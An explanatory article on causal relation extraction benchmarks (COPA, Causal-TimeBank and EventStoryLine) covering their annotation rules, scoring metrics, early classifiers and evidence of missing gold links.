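# Causal Relation Extraction Benchmarks: EventStoryLine, Causal-TimeBank, COPA and What They Test in Language Models

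## What a causal relation benchmark asks a model to do

Causal relation extraction is the natural language processing task of finding which events in a text the writer presents as causing others. A program for this task might process a year of news reports and return a list of causes and effects. Researchers measure how well such programs work with benchmarks, which are collections of texts or questions for which people have already recorded the right answers, called *gold labels*. A program scores by matching these labels. COPA, Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine are three especially widely used benchmarks.

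### One sentence, three tasks

*A Survey of Event Causality Identification* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A car bomb explosion in Algeria resulted in 11 deaths and 31 injuries," which illustrates most of what researchers ask of a model. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (Hagen, Deckers and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three tasks.

1. *Causality detection*: does the text contain a causal claim at all? Here it does. Developers can skip this task, but it makes a cheap filter, since a small, fast model can throw out passages with nothing causal in them before a slower one starts work.
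2. *Candidate extraction*: which phrases might name a cause or an effect? Here they are "a car bomb explosion", "11 deaths" and "31 injuries".
3. *Event causality identification*: for a given pair of candidates, does the text claim that one caused the other? Three phrases make three pairs. The explosion caused the deaths and the explosion caused the injuries. The deaths and the injuries have no causal link, although they stand side by side and share a cause, which makes them an easy pair to get wrong.

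The model's final output is a list of triples. In Webis' *Causality Extraction*, a reference page from a German research group, "The storm caused significant flooding" becomes the storm, the flooding, and a label for the relation between them. Touché, a competition for text-analysis systems, set the same three tasks as the Webis page in 2026. Its version of event causality identification has three possible answers, because a sentence can assert a causal relation, deny one ("sugar does not cause hyperactivity"), or do neither.

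Event causality identification usually works with *event mentions*, the words in a text that name an event or a state. *The Event StoryLine Corpus* (Caselli and Vossen, 2017) counts states as events and normally marks only the one word that carries the meaning, such as "explosion" in "a car bomb explosion". Short mentions make annotations easier to compare. Given "The vase fell and broke", one annotator (a person who labels the text) might mark "vase fell" and "vase broke" while another marks "fell" and "broke", and the scoring program would then need a rule for whether these match.

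Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine both mark single words. *Event Causality Identification with Causal News Corpus* (Tan, Caselli and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls them unsuitable for testing whether a model can find whole cause and effect phrases. Instead, the model receives a text and two event mentions from it, and answers "causal" or "not causal", sometimes also identifying which event is the cause. The two mentions may be in the same sentence or several paragraphs apart.

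### Choosing between two alternatives

COPA, short for Choice of Plausible Alternatives, instead asks a model to choose the more plausible of two alternatives. Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* gives the sample premise "The man broke his toe" and asks whether the cause was "He got a hole in his sock" or "He dropped a hammer on his foot". Other questions ask for a result, such as whether tipping a bottle made the liquid in it freeze or pour out.

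COPA provides no passage in which to look up the answer. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) point out in *SemEval-2012 Task 7* that both alternatives are conceivable and that the premise logically implies neither, so answering requires knowledge of hammers and toes. The model only has to judge that the hammer is a likelier cause of the broken toe than the sock, not that it did cause it. Random guessing gets half the questions right on average.

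### What "A caused B" can mean

The label "A caused B" can stand for three different claims, and much of the difficulty in interpreting benchmark scores comes from confusing them.

A causal relation is *explicit* when the writer states it. In the bomb sentence, the words "resulted in" mark the relation, so a reader who knew nothing about bombs could still find it. "Resulted in" is a *causal signal*, like "because" or "due to". Hagen and colleagues describe the relations found in a text as the author's causal beliefs.

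A text can express a causal relation *implicitly*, leaving the reader to infer it. One of Caselli and Vossen's example sentences reports that an earthquake killed 14 people and left hundreds trapped in collapsed buildings. The sentence doesn't say that the collapse trapped them, but readers can infer it. The line between explicit and implicit relations is partly a matter of convention. "Kill" means "cause to die", but Mirza, Sprugnoli and colleagues (2014), in *Annotating causality in the TempEval-3 corpus*, class such verbs as implicit and leave them out.

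The three benchmarks differ in whether they include causal relations that a reader has to infer. For Causal-TimeBank, Mirza and Tonelli (2014), in *An Analysis of Causality between Events and its Relation to Temporal Information*, told annotators to mark only explicit relations, on the grounds that inferred ones are often ambiguous and would probably lower agreement. For EventStoryLine, Caselli and Vossen had annotators look for any event that explains why another one happened, with or without a causal signal in the text. COPA tests only inferred relations.

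Lastly, the label can mean that B would not have happened without A. In Cheng and colleagues' definition of event causality, this is one of three conditions, any of which is enough. The other two are that A came earlier and helped or hindered B, and that A's happening guarantees B's. These conditions concern the events themselves, but annotators see only the text and cannot observe what would have happened without A. They can apply tests such as those Cécile Grivaz devised in 2010, which Hagen and colleagues recommend, and ask whether the effect came after the cause and whether it would have been less likely without it. Annotators answer the second question from general knowledge, so the answer is again a reader's inference.

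An example in the survey by Cheng and colleagues shows how far a label can depart from its definition. Its two sentences describe a warship that foiled a piracy attempt while escorting merchant vessels. The causal relations listed for them run from "foiled" to "escorting" and from "foiled" to "bid", the word for the attempt. Read literally, foiling the attack caused the attack, and also caused an escort that was already under way. Either the relations are listed in the wrong direction or the labels mark something looser than causation.

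For a case where all three meanings come apart, take sugar. Many people have believed that it makes children hyperactive. Hagen and colleagues note that such claims may still turn up on the internet, although Wolraich and colleagues refuted the idea in 1995. Now compare two invented sentences:

- "The children were hyperactive because they had eaten so much sugar." The writer claims the relation and many readers would accept it, but the sugar was not the cause.
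- "The children ate a lot of sugar at the party and were hyperactive all evening." The writer claims nothing. Many readers would infer the relation anyway, and the sugar was still not the cause.

An annotator following Causal-TimeBank's rules would mark only the "because" sentence. One looking for explanations, as in EventStoryLine, might mark both sentences, and one recording true causes would mark neither. So if a model learned the medical finding in training and therefore labels the "because" sentence "not causal", it is marked wrong. That is fair if the task is to identify what the writer claimed, but it means that a high score on such a corpus doesn't measure how much a model knows about real causes. Hagen and colleagues rewrote about half of the causal news sentences in their own corpus so that each denied the relation it used to state, and warned users not to treat anything in the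 data as true.

### Scores and agreement

For event pairs, researchers report *precision*, *recall* and *F1*. In a study by Mirza and colleagues, annotators marked 95 causal links between already labelled events in 100 news documents. A rule-based program that looked for causal verbs and signals in particular grammatical positions proposed 52 links in the same documents. The published scores imply that 22 of those matched the annotators' links.

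- Precision is the share of proposed links that are right: 22/52 = 0.42.
- Recall is the share of gold links that the program found: 22/95 = 0.23.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: $F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.30$.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A program with precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.55. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because most pairs of events in a text have no causal connection. A program that always answered "not causal" would be right about nearly all of them, but its recall and F1 would be zero. COPA is usually scored by accuracy, which works there because each question has two options and exactly one is right.

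People assign the gold labels, and they disagree. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 event pairs, and each marks 10 as causal, with 5 in common. They agree on 90 of the 100 pairs, but 85 of those are pairs that neither marked as causal.

The *Dice coefficient* ignores the 85 pairs that neither annotator marked. It is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks, so 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. This equals the F1 score when one annotator's marks are treated as predictions and the other's as gold labels. Dice suits a corpus in which annotators find the causal pairs themselves, because there is no list of rejected pairs to count.

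*Cohen's kappa* keeps all 100 pairs but subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two people each marked a random tenth of the pairs as causal. They would both say "causal" 1% of the time and both say "not causal" 81% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

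Caselli and Vossen's annotators reached a Dice agreement score of 0.638 when marking which events in a document explain which others. Gordon and colleagues report a kappa of 0.965 for people answering COPA questions. The measures differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but one would expect higher agreement on COPA because choosing the better of two short sentences leaves much less room for disagreement than searching a whole article for explanations.

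### Fine-tuned and prompted models

The scores in this field come from two kinds of language model. A *fine-tuned* model is a general model, already trained on a very large body of text, that is trained further on labelled examples of the task. A *prompted* model gets no extra training, only instructions in plain language and at most a few worked examples.

Fine-tuning was the standard method when Tan and colleagues ran a competition on news sentences in 2022, and all the leading entries used it. The best F1 was 0.86 for detecting whether a sentence is causal and 0.54 for the much harder task of marking the exact cause, effect and signal phrases. Since 2023, according to Cheng and colleagues, researchers have increasingly turned to prompting large language models.

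A fine-tuned model can learn a benchmark's labeling rules from its training examples, but a prompted model has only the prompt to go on. Causal-TimeBank, for example, counts implicit relations as "not causal", and fine-tuning exposes a model to thousands of pairs labeled under that rule. If a prompt just asks whether one event caused the other, the model may answer "yes" to an implicit relation that any reader would accept, and the scoring program will count the answer as an error. Some of the difference between fine-tuned and prompted models' scores therefore comes from labeling rules rather than ability.

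### Why researchers built them

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon introduced COPA, the first of the three benchmarks, in 2011. It grew out of research on commonsense reasoning, where experts had for decades written everyday knowledge as logical formulas and tested them on a handful of challenge problems. By then, other groups were mining such knowledge from millions of sentences. Gordon and colleagues explain that the field had no common way to compare these approaches, and that a useful benchmark had to be in ordinary language, large, and easy for a computer to grade.

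Causal-TimeBank followed in 2014. Mirza and Tonelli expected causal information to help with question answering, summarisation and decision support. Hagen and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 5% of web searches are causal questions. At the time, nobody could say which extraction method was best. Earlier groups had reported F1 scores of 37.4% and 57.9% on pairs of events joined by "and", and another had reported 46.9% on 20 CNN articles that were not freely available. Mirza and Tonelli added their causal labels to TimeBank, a free news corpus that many researchers already used to study the order of events.

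Caselli and Vossen introduced EventStoryLine in 2017 for news analysis. They observed that software could already detect that a story was spreading, but people still had to read the articles and piece together what had happened and why. They wanted systems that could rebuild the plot of a news story from many reports, and they needed a corpus to test such systems.

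## How Causal-TimeBank marks causes stated in the text

Mirza and colleagues added their causal labels to TimeBank, a corpus of 183 news articles. *TimeBank 1.2 Documentation* (Pustejovsky, Littman and colleagues, 2006) lists the sources as the Wall Street Journal, two newswires, and transcripts from broadcasters such as CNN. TimeBank's annotators had already marked events, dates and the order in which things happened. They counted anything a reader could date, or place before or after something else, as an event, whether the text expressed it as a verb ("exploded") or a noun ("explosion"). Mirza and colleagues kept those events and added two tags, one for causal links and one for causal signals.

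### Links and signals

A causal link joins exactly two events and runs from the cause, its *source*, to the effect, its *target*. A causal signal covers the whole expression that marks the relation, such as "because of", "so that" or "that's why". Verbs such as "caused" also express causation but do not get the signal tag.

Mirza's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events*, gives the example of a 1989 report that Hewlett-Packard acquired 730,070 shares in the company Octel "as a result of" a stock purchase agreement. The annotator tags "as a result of" as a signal, then creates a link with "agreement" as its source and "acquired" as its target, and records the signal's ID in the link. The effect comes before the cause in this sentence, as it does in 167 of the finished corpus's 318 links, so a model that assumes causes come first would get the direction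 of those links wrong.

### Cause, enable and prevent

Mirza and colleagues used force dynamics to decide which wordings state a causal relation. This is the linguist Leonard Talmy's theory that people understand causation in terms of forces that push things along or hold them back. The psychologist Phillip Wolff had used it to divide causation into causing, enabling and preventing. Wolff and Grace Song had also listed English verbs for each, such as "force" and "persuade" for causing, "allow" and "help" for enabling, and "block" and "deter" for preventing.

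Annotators marked a link only where one of five constructions joined two events.

| Construction | Example from the guidelines | Cause → effect |
|---|---|---|
| Causal verb with a noun | "The purchase enabled the diversification of their business" | purchase → diversification |
| Causal verb with a clause | "The blast caused the boat to heel violently" | blast → heel |
| Verb of influence | "crisis affects the launch of the All Progressives Congress" | crisis → launch |
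| Verb of connection | "An earthquake in North America was linked to a tsunami in Japan" | tsunami → earthquake |
| Causal signal | "It cut the dividend due to its third-quarter loss" | loss → cut |

The earthquake example is physically backwards, since earthquakes cause tsunamis. An annotator is still supposed to label the tsunami as the cause, because the label records what the text states.

The guidelines offer paraphrase as a test for verbs that are hard to classify. "Affect" counts as causal because a writer could usually replace it with "cause", "enable" or "prevent". Mirza suggests rewording "The board authorized the purchase of the stocks" to say that the board's authorization caused the stocks to be purchased. The sentence still makes sense, so "authorize" counts as an enabling verb.

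### What the rules leave out

Besides verbs like "kill", the April 2014 guidelines excluded "and", "after" and "when", although each can suggest a cause. Most readers of "Fuel tanks had leaked and contaminated the soil" would say that the leak caused the contamination, but Mirza and colleagues left such cases out because "and" is ambiguous. Annotators who judged this kind of sentence in an earlier project by Steven Bethard and others agreed with a kappa of only 0.556. For "after" and "when", annotators were to record only the order in time. Both events also had to be in the same sentence, which ruled out most uses of "so" as a connector, since it usually refers back to the previous sentence.

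Two of these exclusions were later relaxed. By August 2014, Mirza and Tonelli allowed links across sentences if the text contained one of the listed constructions. The later guidelines still excluded "after" and "when", but they admitted "and" where the context made it causal. Annotators tagged "and" as a signal in only 5 of its 1,045 occurrences.

That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with some of the links annotators marked. Seven are signaled by the verb "follow", as in "A steep rise in world oil prices followed the Kuwait invasion", and six more by "in the wake of". Mirza acknowledges that "follow" sometimes expresses only order in time. The rules can therefore allow a causal link when a report says that a price rise "followed" the invasion, but not when it says that prices rose "after" the invasion.

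### Effects that never happened

In "The purchase prevented a future transfer", the guidelines make "purchase" the source and "transfer" the target, so the transfer is labelled as an effect although it never took place. Causal-TimeBank has only one type of causal link, so the annotation would be the same if the purchase had caused the transfer. Twelve of the 318 links in the finished corpus are based on verbs of prevention: "avoid", "block", "keep", "prevent" and "protect".

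Negated claims raise a similar problem. In the guidelines' example "Serotonin deficiency may not cause depression", "deficiency" is the source and "depression" is the target. The negation is marked only on the verb "cause", so a program that reads only the links would extract the opposite of what the writer said.

Mirza and colleagues recognized this difficulty and defined one attribute for whether an event happened, did not happen or was only possible, and another for whether the writer was certain. The version of TimeBank they used had neither attribute, and the published corpus doesn't include them either. TimeBank also contained 2,932 links of another kind, some of which record whether a writer presents an event as fact. FBK, the Italian research institute that distributes Causal-TimeBank, left these links out because it considered them irrelevant to the task.

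Causal-TimeBank has too few prevention links to affect a score much, but they matter more to anyone using extracted links as a record of what happened.

### The rule-based pilot

Before annotating much by hand, Mirza and colleagues tested how far simple rules would go. They ran a program over TimeBank and a second news corpus, AQUAINT, about 100,000 words in all. The program worked in three steps:

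1. A parser worked out the grammatical connections between the words of each sentence.
2. Another tool judged whether ambiguous connectives were causal. "Since", for example, can mean "because" or "from that time on".
3. The program searched for a listed verb or signal with grammatical connections to two events, and created a link between them.

The program found 173 links, 111 from signals and 62 from verbs. The researchers checked them by hand and judged 105 correct, a precision of 0.61. Enabling verbs with a clause gave 17 correct links out of 24. Preventing verbs gave only 4 out of 18, partly because "hold" and "keep" have many other uses. For example, in a sentence about a group that "plans to hold a news conference", the program marked the planning as a cause.

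Other mistakes came from the parser, which tended to attach a connective to the nearest verb. In one sentence, StatesWest Airlines withdrew its offer to acquire Mesa Airlines because Mesa did not respond. The program linked the lack of response to "acquire" instead of "withdrew".

Precision was only 0.42 on the 100 TimeBank documents that the researchers then annotated themselves, which are also the source of the F1 of 0.30 in the previous section. The choice of documents probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.61 and 0.42, because a person who is asked whether a proposed link is right may well accept one that they would not have marked unprompted.

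The program also missed many links because its list of signals was too short. The list included "due to" but not "due mostly to" or "thanks in part to".

### The corpus and its gaps

The 100 documents contained 144 causal links. Only 95 of those joined events that TimeBank had already marked. Mirza and colleagues' annotators had to add 61 events to record the rest, because TimeBank's makers were interested in time and had skipped some events that mattered causally.

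The finished corpus, which Mirza and Tonelli described in August 2014, covers all 183 documents. It has 6,811 events, 318 causal links and 171 causal signals, compared with 5,118 temporal links. Seventy-four of the documents have no causal links. Annotators added 137 events, about 2% of the total, which increased the number of causal links by around 56%. More than a third of the causal links therefore involve events missing from the original annotation.

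Mirza's count of what marks each link shows how much rests on a few expressions:

- Signals mark 180 links. "Because" accounts for 40, "because of" for 23 and "by" for 21.
- Verbs mark 115. The most frequent is "reflect", with 17, as in a fall in income "reflecting the damages from Hurricane Hugo".
- About 23 have neither, and depend on other wording such as "means that" or "essential to".

Annotators tagged 40 of the 43 occurrences of "because" as causal signals, but only 20 of 296 for "by" and 10 of 360 for "from". This makes "by" much harder for a program to classify than "because", and "from" harder still.

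The evidence on annotator agreement is limited because it comes from only five documents. Two annotators marked them independently and reached a Dice coefficient of 0.844 on signals and 0.73 on links. At 1.4 links per document, five documents would contain about seven links, so a single decision could change the link score considerably. With seven links marked by each annotator, sharing five would give a Dice of 0.71 and sharing six would give 0.86. Mirza and Tonelli gave the same figures for the finished corpus, even though the rules on "and" and on sentence boundaries had changed since April.

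There is also direct evidence that the annotators overlooked some links, and it comes from the first programs trained on the corpus.

### The first classifiers

In 2014, Mirza and Tonelli built two support vector machines, classifiers that learn from labelled examples how to separate classes using a list of features. One decided whether each word was part of a causal signal. The other took every pair of events within a sentence or across two neighbouring sentences and decided whether the first caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither.

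For each pair, the link classifier received:

- the two event words, their parts of speech, tense and aspect
- how many sentences and other events lay between them
- the grammatical path from one to the other
- any causal signal between or before them
- any link for time that TimeBank's annotators had recorded.

The researchers split the corpus into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They also removed features one at a time to see which mattered.

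| Link extraction, 2014 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Classifier, signals marked by people | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| The same without grammatical paths | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| The same without links for time | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| The same without signals | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Classifier, signals found by the other classifier | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

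The system's F1 of 0.48 is inflated because people had already marked the causal signals for it. When it relied on the signal classifier instead, F1 fell to 0.34, even with human-marked events and time links. Removing the signals lowered performance by far the most, as one would expect from a corpus in which most links were marked because a signal was present.

Of the 150 links the link classifier proposed, 112 were correct and only 8 had cause and effect reversed. The signal classifier had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.42. Mirza and Tonelli found that its false positives were real causal signals that the annotators had missed.

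In 2016 Mirza used hand-written rules for causal verbs, which follow a regular pattern because the cause is usually the subject and the effect the object, and a classifier for causal signals, which are more ambiguous. The combination reached an F1 of 0.40 on Causal-TimeBank. The verb rules alone proposed 61 links, 11 of which did not match the gold labels. Mirza reread those 11 and judged that 7 were real causal links that the annotators had not marked.

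*CATENA* (Mirza and Tonelli, 2016) combined this approach with a system for ordering events in time. To help the classifier handle unfamiliar vocabulary, it replaced the event words in the features with a measure of similarity in meaning. CATENA scored an F1 of 0.62 on 20 news articles from outside the corpus, but those articles contained only 26 causal links, so the score does not show an improvement over the earlier 0.40. CATENA proposed 19 links and got 14 right, 11 of which the verb rules could find alone. It found none of the 5 links in a second test set.

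### What a score on the corpus measures

Causal-TimeBank tests whether a system can understand causal language. The system has to recognize words such as "because", distinguish the causal "by" in "damaged by the earthquake" from hundreds of other uses of "by", find the two events that the word connects, and work out which is the cause. Sometimes it must also accept a cause that comes after its effect. In one sentence, analysts questioned how much impact a retirement package would have, because few jobs would end up being eliminated. The annotators marked the job cuts as the cause of the questioning. Mirza explains that the real cause is what the analysts knew about the cuts, which the corpus has no way to mark.

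Causal-TimeBank cannot test whether a system can infer an unstated cause. *Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a news report in which one sentence says that more than ten people died on the way to hospital, and the next says that a suicide car bomb exploded among men playing volleyball. Readers understand that the bomb killed them, but under the corpus's rules the pair gets no link because no causal wording connects the deaths to the explosion. Some newer corpora, such as *PubMedCausal* (2026) for biomedical text, label explicit and implicit relations separately, so researchers can score each kind on its own.

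Causal-TimeBank has no such label. Webis' *CausalTimeBank (CTB)*, a ready-made version for testing current systems, describes its annotations as explicit causal relations, but a pair may lack a link because the events are unrelated, because the cause is real but unstated, or because the annotators overlooked it. If a model answers "causal" for such a pair, the only way to find the reason for the mismatch is to reread the sentences, as Mirza did with those 11.

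## How EventStoryLine marks events that explain other events

EventStoryLine includes many of the causal relations that Causal-TimeBank leaves out because the text doesn't state them explicitly. Caselli and Vossen's annotators read a news article, picked an event and asked why it had happened. If another event in the article answered the question, they joined the two with a *plot link*, whether or not the text contained a causal word. They could not add a cause that the article left out, even if they knew it.

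### From story structure to plot links

Caselli and Vossen (2016), in *The Storyline Annotation and Representation Scheme (StaR)*, took their model of a story from the narrative theorist Mieke Bal. In Bal's account, *rising actions* build tension, a *climax* brings it to its peak and *falling actions* resolve it. Caselli and Vossen hoped to find the climax of a news story by counting each event's links, since the central event should have the most.

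One example comes from a report that police officers in Brooklyn shot and killed 16-year-old Kimani Gray because he allegedly pointed a gun at them. Rising-action links run from "pointed" to both "shot" and "killed", and a falling-action link runs from "shot" to "killed". With a link from a second article, the shooting had the most links, which made it the climax.

For the 2017 corpus, annotators first chose which pairs of events to link, then labeled each pair as either a rising action or a falling action. An event is a rising action if it causes or enables the other event, or is part of the circumstances that led to it. It is a falling action if it is an actual or expected outcome of the other event.

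The labels seem to have changed meaning between the two papers. In the 2016 paper, a death that followed a shooting got a falling-action link, but in the 2017 paper's main example, a death that followed an earthquake got a rising-action link. Gao, Choubey and Huang (2019), in *Modeling Document-level Causal Structures for Event Causal Relation Identification*, took the labels to show which event of a pair is the cause, but then ignored them and tested only whether a program could tell that two events were linked.

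Plot links also cover more than causation. They include the three relations that Causal-TimeBank recognizes, which are causing, enabling and preventing, and four others:

- *contingency*, where one event depends on another
- *sub-event*, where one is part of another, as looting can be part of a riot
- *entailment*, where one implies another, as a conviction implies a trial
- *co-participation*, where the same people take part in both, as when police arrest a suspect who later goes on trial.

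Caselli and Vossen call the relation that EventStoryLine marks between events "loose causal and temporal". A riot doesn't cause looting in quite the way that an earthquake causes a building to collapse, and an arrest doesn't cause a trial just because the same person is involved. Later researchers have mostly used the corpus to test whether models can identify causes, so a prompt that asks "Did A cause B?" is narrower than the question the annotators answered.

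Some events cannot have a plot link. Annotators skipped reporting verbs such as "said", because the story depends on the event being reported. They also skipped verbs such as "spark", which they treated as markers of a relation between two other events. In a sentence about a 2004 quake off Aceh "sparking a tsunami", the link runs from the quake to the tsunami. The annotators recorded "sparking" as the signal and marked the link as explicitly causal.

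### Four links in one sentence

Caselli and Vossen illustrate plot links with the earthquake sentence from the first section, "The earthquake killed 14 and left hundred trapped in collapsed buildings". They draw four links and label them all as rising actions. Only one of the four would qualify under Causal-TimeBank's rules, which require a causal construction from a fixed set.

| Plot link | What connects the events in the text | Causal-TimeBank |
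|---|---|---|
| earthquake → killed | The verb "kill" | No |
| earthquake → trapped | "Left", followed by the result | Yes |
| earthquake → collapsed | Nothing | No |
| collapsed → trapped | "In" | No |

The earthquake and the deaths are the clearest cause and effect in the sentence, but Mirza and colleagues excluded verbs whose meaning includes the effect, such as "kill". They include the link to "trapped" because "leave" is on their list of enabling verbs, alongside "allow" and "permit", and the sentence has the form "X left Y in some state". The label "enabling" is a little odd here, since the earthquake did more than enable people to be trapped.

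No words connect the earthquake to the collapse. "Collapsed" only describes the buildings, and readers infer the cause from what they know about earthquakes. "In" only marks where the people were. If the reporter had written "trapped by the collapse of buildings", Causal-TimeBank would probably have accepted the link between the collapse and the trapping too, because "by" is one of its causal signals.

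Caselli and Vossen define plot links as non-transitive, meaning that a link from A to B and a link from B to C do not produce a link from A to C. Annotators therefore can't infer the link from the earthquake to "trapped" just because the earthquake made the buildings collapse and the collapse trapped people. They have to ask "why were people trapped?" and accept the earthquake itself as an answer. This avoids stretched explanations in long chains of events, but an annotator who doesn't think to ask about a pair will leave it unlinked.

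### From 2,265 links to 5,519

Caselli and Vossen took their articles from the Event Coreference Bank+ (ECB+), a news corpus whose makers had marked which mentions refer to the same event. They chose 22 topics about calamities such as earthquakes, shootings, accidents and trials. Version 0.9 of EventStoryLine, from their 2017 paper, has 258 documents and 7,275 event mentions.

The annotators marked 2,265 plot links by hand, 1,147 rising actions and 1,118 falling actions. This is almost nine links per document, compared with fewer than two in Causal-TimeBank. Only 117 of the links, about 5%, are explicit causal relations, so a program that relied on words such as "because" would miss nearly all the links.

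The annotators could link only events already marked in ECB+. Those events appear only in sentences that mention the topic event, so if a reporter explained in another sentence why a building was unsafe, that explanation cannot appear among the links.

Caselli and Vossen then expanded the set of links automatically by copying each link to other mentions of the same events. Suppose an article refers to a shooting three times, as "shooting", "attack" and "gunfire", and to the resulting trial twice. If an annotator linked one mention of the shooting to one mention of the trial, the same relation holds between their other mentions, so one link can become six. The expanded corpus has 5,519 links, nearly 60% of which are copies.

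Copying links to other mentions of the same event keeps a program from being unfairly marked wrong for linking "gunfire" to "trial" when the annotator linked "shooting" to "trial". But copying also gives more weight to events that reporters mention often, and it multiplies any mistakes.

*Identifying while Learning for Document Event Causality Identification* (2024) describes some of the resulting errors. Its researchers drew each document's links as a network and looked for loops, in which an event is among its own causes. They found loops in 16 documents. Some links joined two mentions of the same event, making the event its own cause. After they removed those links, six documents still had loops, and three people checked them by hand. The researchers suspected that copying had introduced the false links.

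### How well the experts agreed

Two experts annotated the corpus. They trained together first, discussing their decisions and adding more specific rules for choosing pairs. Caselli and Vossen then measured the annotators' agreement on four topics with the Dice coefficient, which averaged 0.638.

Agreement depended on the kind of story, at 0.72 for a shooting and 0.48 for an escape from prison. Caselli and Vossen suggest that reporters tell some stories in a more linear way than others. A shooting has an obvious central event with causes before it and consequences after it, while an escape is a series of actions by the same people, and it is less clear which actions explain which others.

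The experts found it much harder to decide which events to link than to label the links. Average agreement was still 0.638 when they had to match on the label (rising or falling action) as well as the pair, so they almost never disagreed about the label once both had chosen the same pair.

Dice is equivalent to F1, so the score of 0.638 gives a rough idea of how well one expert could predict the other's links. This score comes from only four topics and from links marked by hand, whereas researchers usually score models on the expanded set. Still, a model that scored far above 0.638 would probably have learned these annotators' habits as well as the meaning of the articles.

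### Three simple baselines

Caselli and Vossen tested three simple programs on 16 topics, which contained 4,027 links after copying. The programs received the events that people had marked, so they did not have to find them.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair all events in text order | 0.156 | 0.988 | 0.265 |
| Pair events whose words are associated | 0.137 | 0.174 | 0.137 |
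| The same, for events tied to the same time expression | 0.227 | 0.091 | 0.121 |

The program that paired everything found nearly every link, but about five in six of its pairs were wrong. Any F1 score on this version of the task should be compared with 0.265, which a program can get without using the article's text.

The other two programs used word statistics. Caselli and Vossen collected 1,609 word pairs likely to express cause and effect, partly from dictionaries of word relations. They measured how much more often the words in each pair occurred together than chance would predict, and the programs linked any two events whose words scored within the typical range for these pairs. Both programs did worse than pairing all events, so general word association was little help in finding which events explain which in a given article. Requiring the events to share a time expression raised precision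 but missed any explanation that linked events on different days.

Caselli and Vossen also scored the programs on the labels, with every link labelled as a rising action from the event mentioned first to the one mentioned later. The program that paired everything had a precision of 0.07, which rose to 0.123 when they counted only pairs within a sentence. They concluded that writers tend to put events in logical order within a sentence but not across an article. This fits news writing, where a report usually opens with the outcome and gives the background later.

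### What the crowd found that the experts missed

Caselli and Vossen did not give their two expert annotators a list of event pairs to judge, because a list of every possible pair would have been very long. A missing link can therefore mean that an annotator rejected the pair or that neither annotator considered it. *Crowdsourcing StoryLines* (Caselli and Inel, 2018) provides evidence about how often links were missing by mistake.

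Caselli and Inel asked paid workers on a crowdsourcing website to judge 7,778 event pairs from 1,204 sentences in the corpus, covering all 22 topics. Both events in a pair were always in the same sentence. For each pair, workers could tick "A causes B", "A is caused by B" or neither. The researchers gave them no guidelines or examples, to avoid steering them.

In a pilot on four topics, workers agreed less as the number of pairs on the screen grew, so Caselli and Inel limited each unit of work to six pairs. Fifteen workers judged each unit, for two cents each. In the main experiment, 697 workers made 27,675 judgements.

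Caselli and Inel used a method called CrowdTruth to give each possible relation a score between 0 and 1, instead of taking a simple majority vote. The score is the share of workers who chose the relation, with more weight for workers who tended to agree with others. A researcher can then keep only the relations above a chosen threshold. The raw judgements are public, so others can choose a different threshold.

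The table compares the crowd's relations with the 1,540 that the experts had marked in the same sentences. For precision, recall and F1, a crowd relation counts as correct only if the experts marked the same relation in the same direction. The last column comes from a separate check, in which Caselli and Inel reread 20% of the pairs that the crowd had marked and the experts had not.

| Threshold | Crowd relations | Precision | Recall | F1 | Crowd-only pairs judged valid |
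|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 174 | 0.764 | 0.086 | 0.155 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 440 | 0.670 | 0.191 | 0.297 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 838 | 0.547 | 0.298 | 0.386 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 1,540 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2,654 | 0.316 | 0.546 | 0.401 | 50% |

The crowd's best F1 was 0.424. It rose to 0.469 when Caselli and Inel ignored direction and counted only whether the crowd had found the right pairs. When the crowd and the experts had both linked a pair, they agreed on which event was the cause more than 90% of the time at every threshold. Like the experts, the crowd found it much harder to decide which events were connected than to decide which one was the cause.

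The crowd may be more reliable than its precision suggests. At the 0.7 threshold it marked 827 pairs, ignoring direction, and 342 of those were missing from the experts' annotations. Caselli and Inel checked some of the missing pairs and judged 63% of them valid. If that sample is typical, the experts missed around 217 good pairs, and about 85% of the crowd's pairs were right. The same calculation at the 0.5 threshold gives roughly 700 missed pairs, nearly half as many as the experts marked.

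These estimates may be too high. Caselli and Inel knew the pairs they were checking came from the crowd, and it is easier to accept a link someone else has proposed than to come up with it. The samples were also small, with about 70 pairs at the 0.7 threshold. But even if the true rate were much lower, the experts' annotations would still look incomplete.

In one of the two main kinds of invalid pair, workers linked events from different times. For example, one sentence reported an earthquake that killed at least five people in a region where a quake had set off a tsunami in 2004, and workers linked the killing to the 2004 quake. This mistake was the most common down to a threshold of 0.7.

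At lower thresholds, more of the errors were doubtful explanations. In an article about a prison escape, a man took officers hostage, forced them to drive to Baytown, Texas, and restrained them in the back of the van. The crowd linked the driving to the restraining. Caselli and Inel thought "because he took them hostage" explained why the officers were restrained much better than "because he drove them".

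The crowd also missed many of the experts' links, finding only 59% of them even at the 0.5 threshold. The wording of the task probably explains some of this. The experts could mark a sub-event or a circumstance, whereas the workers saw only the word "causes" and may have taken it more strictly.

Some answers scored as false positives on EventStoryLine are therefore correct. Scoring them as errors lowers a model's measured precision, especially if the model is prompted and has never seen the experts' labels.

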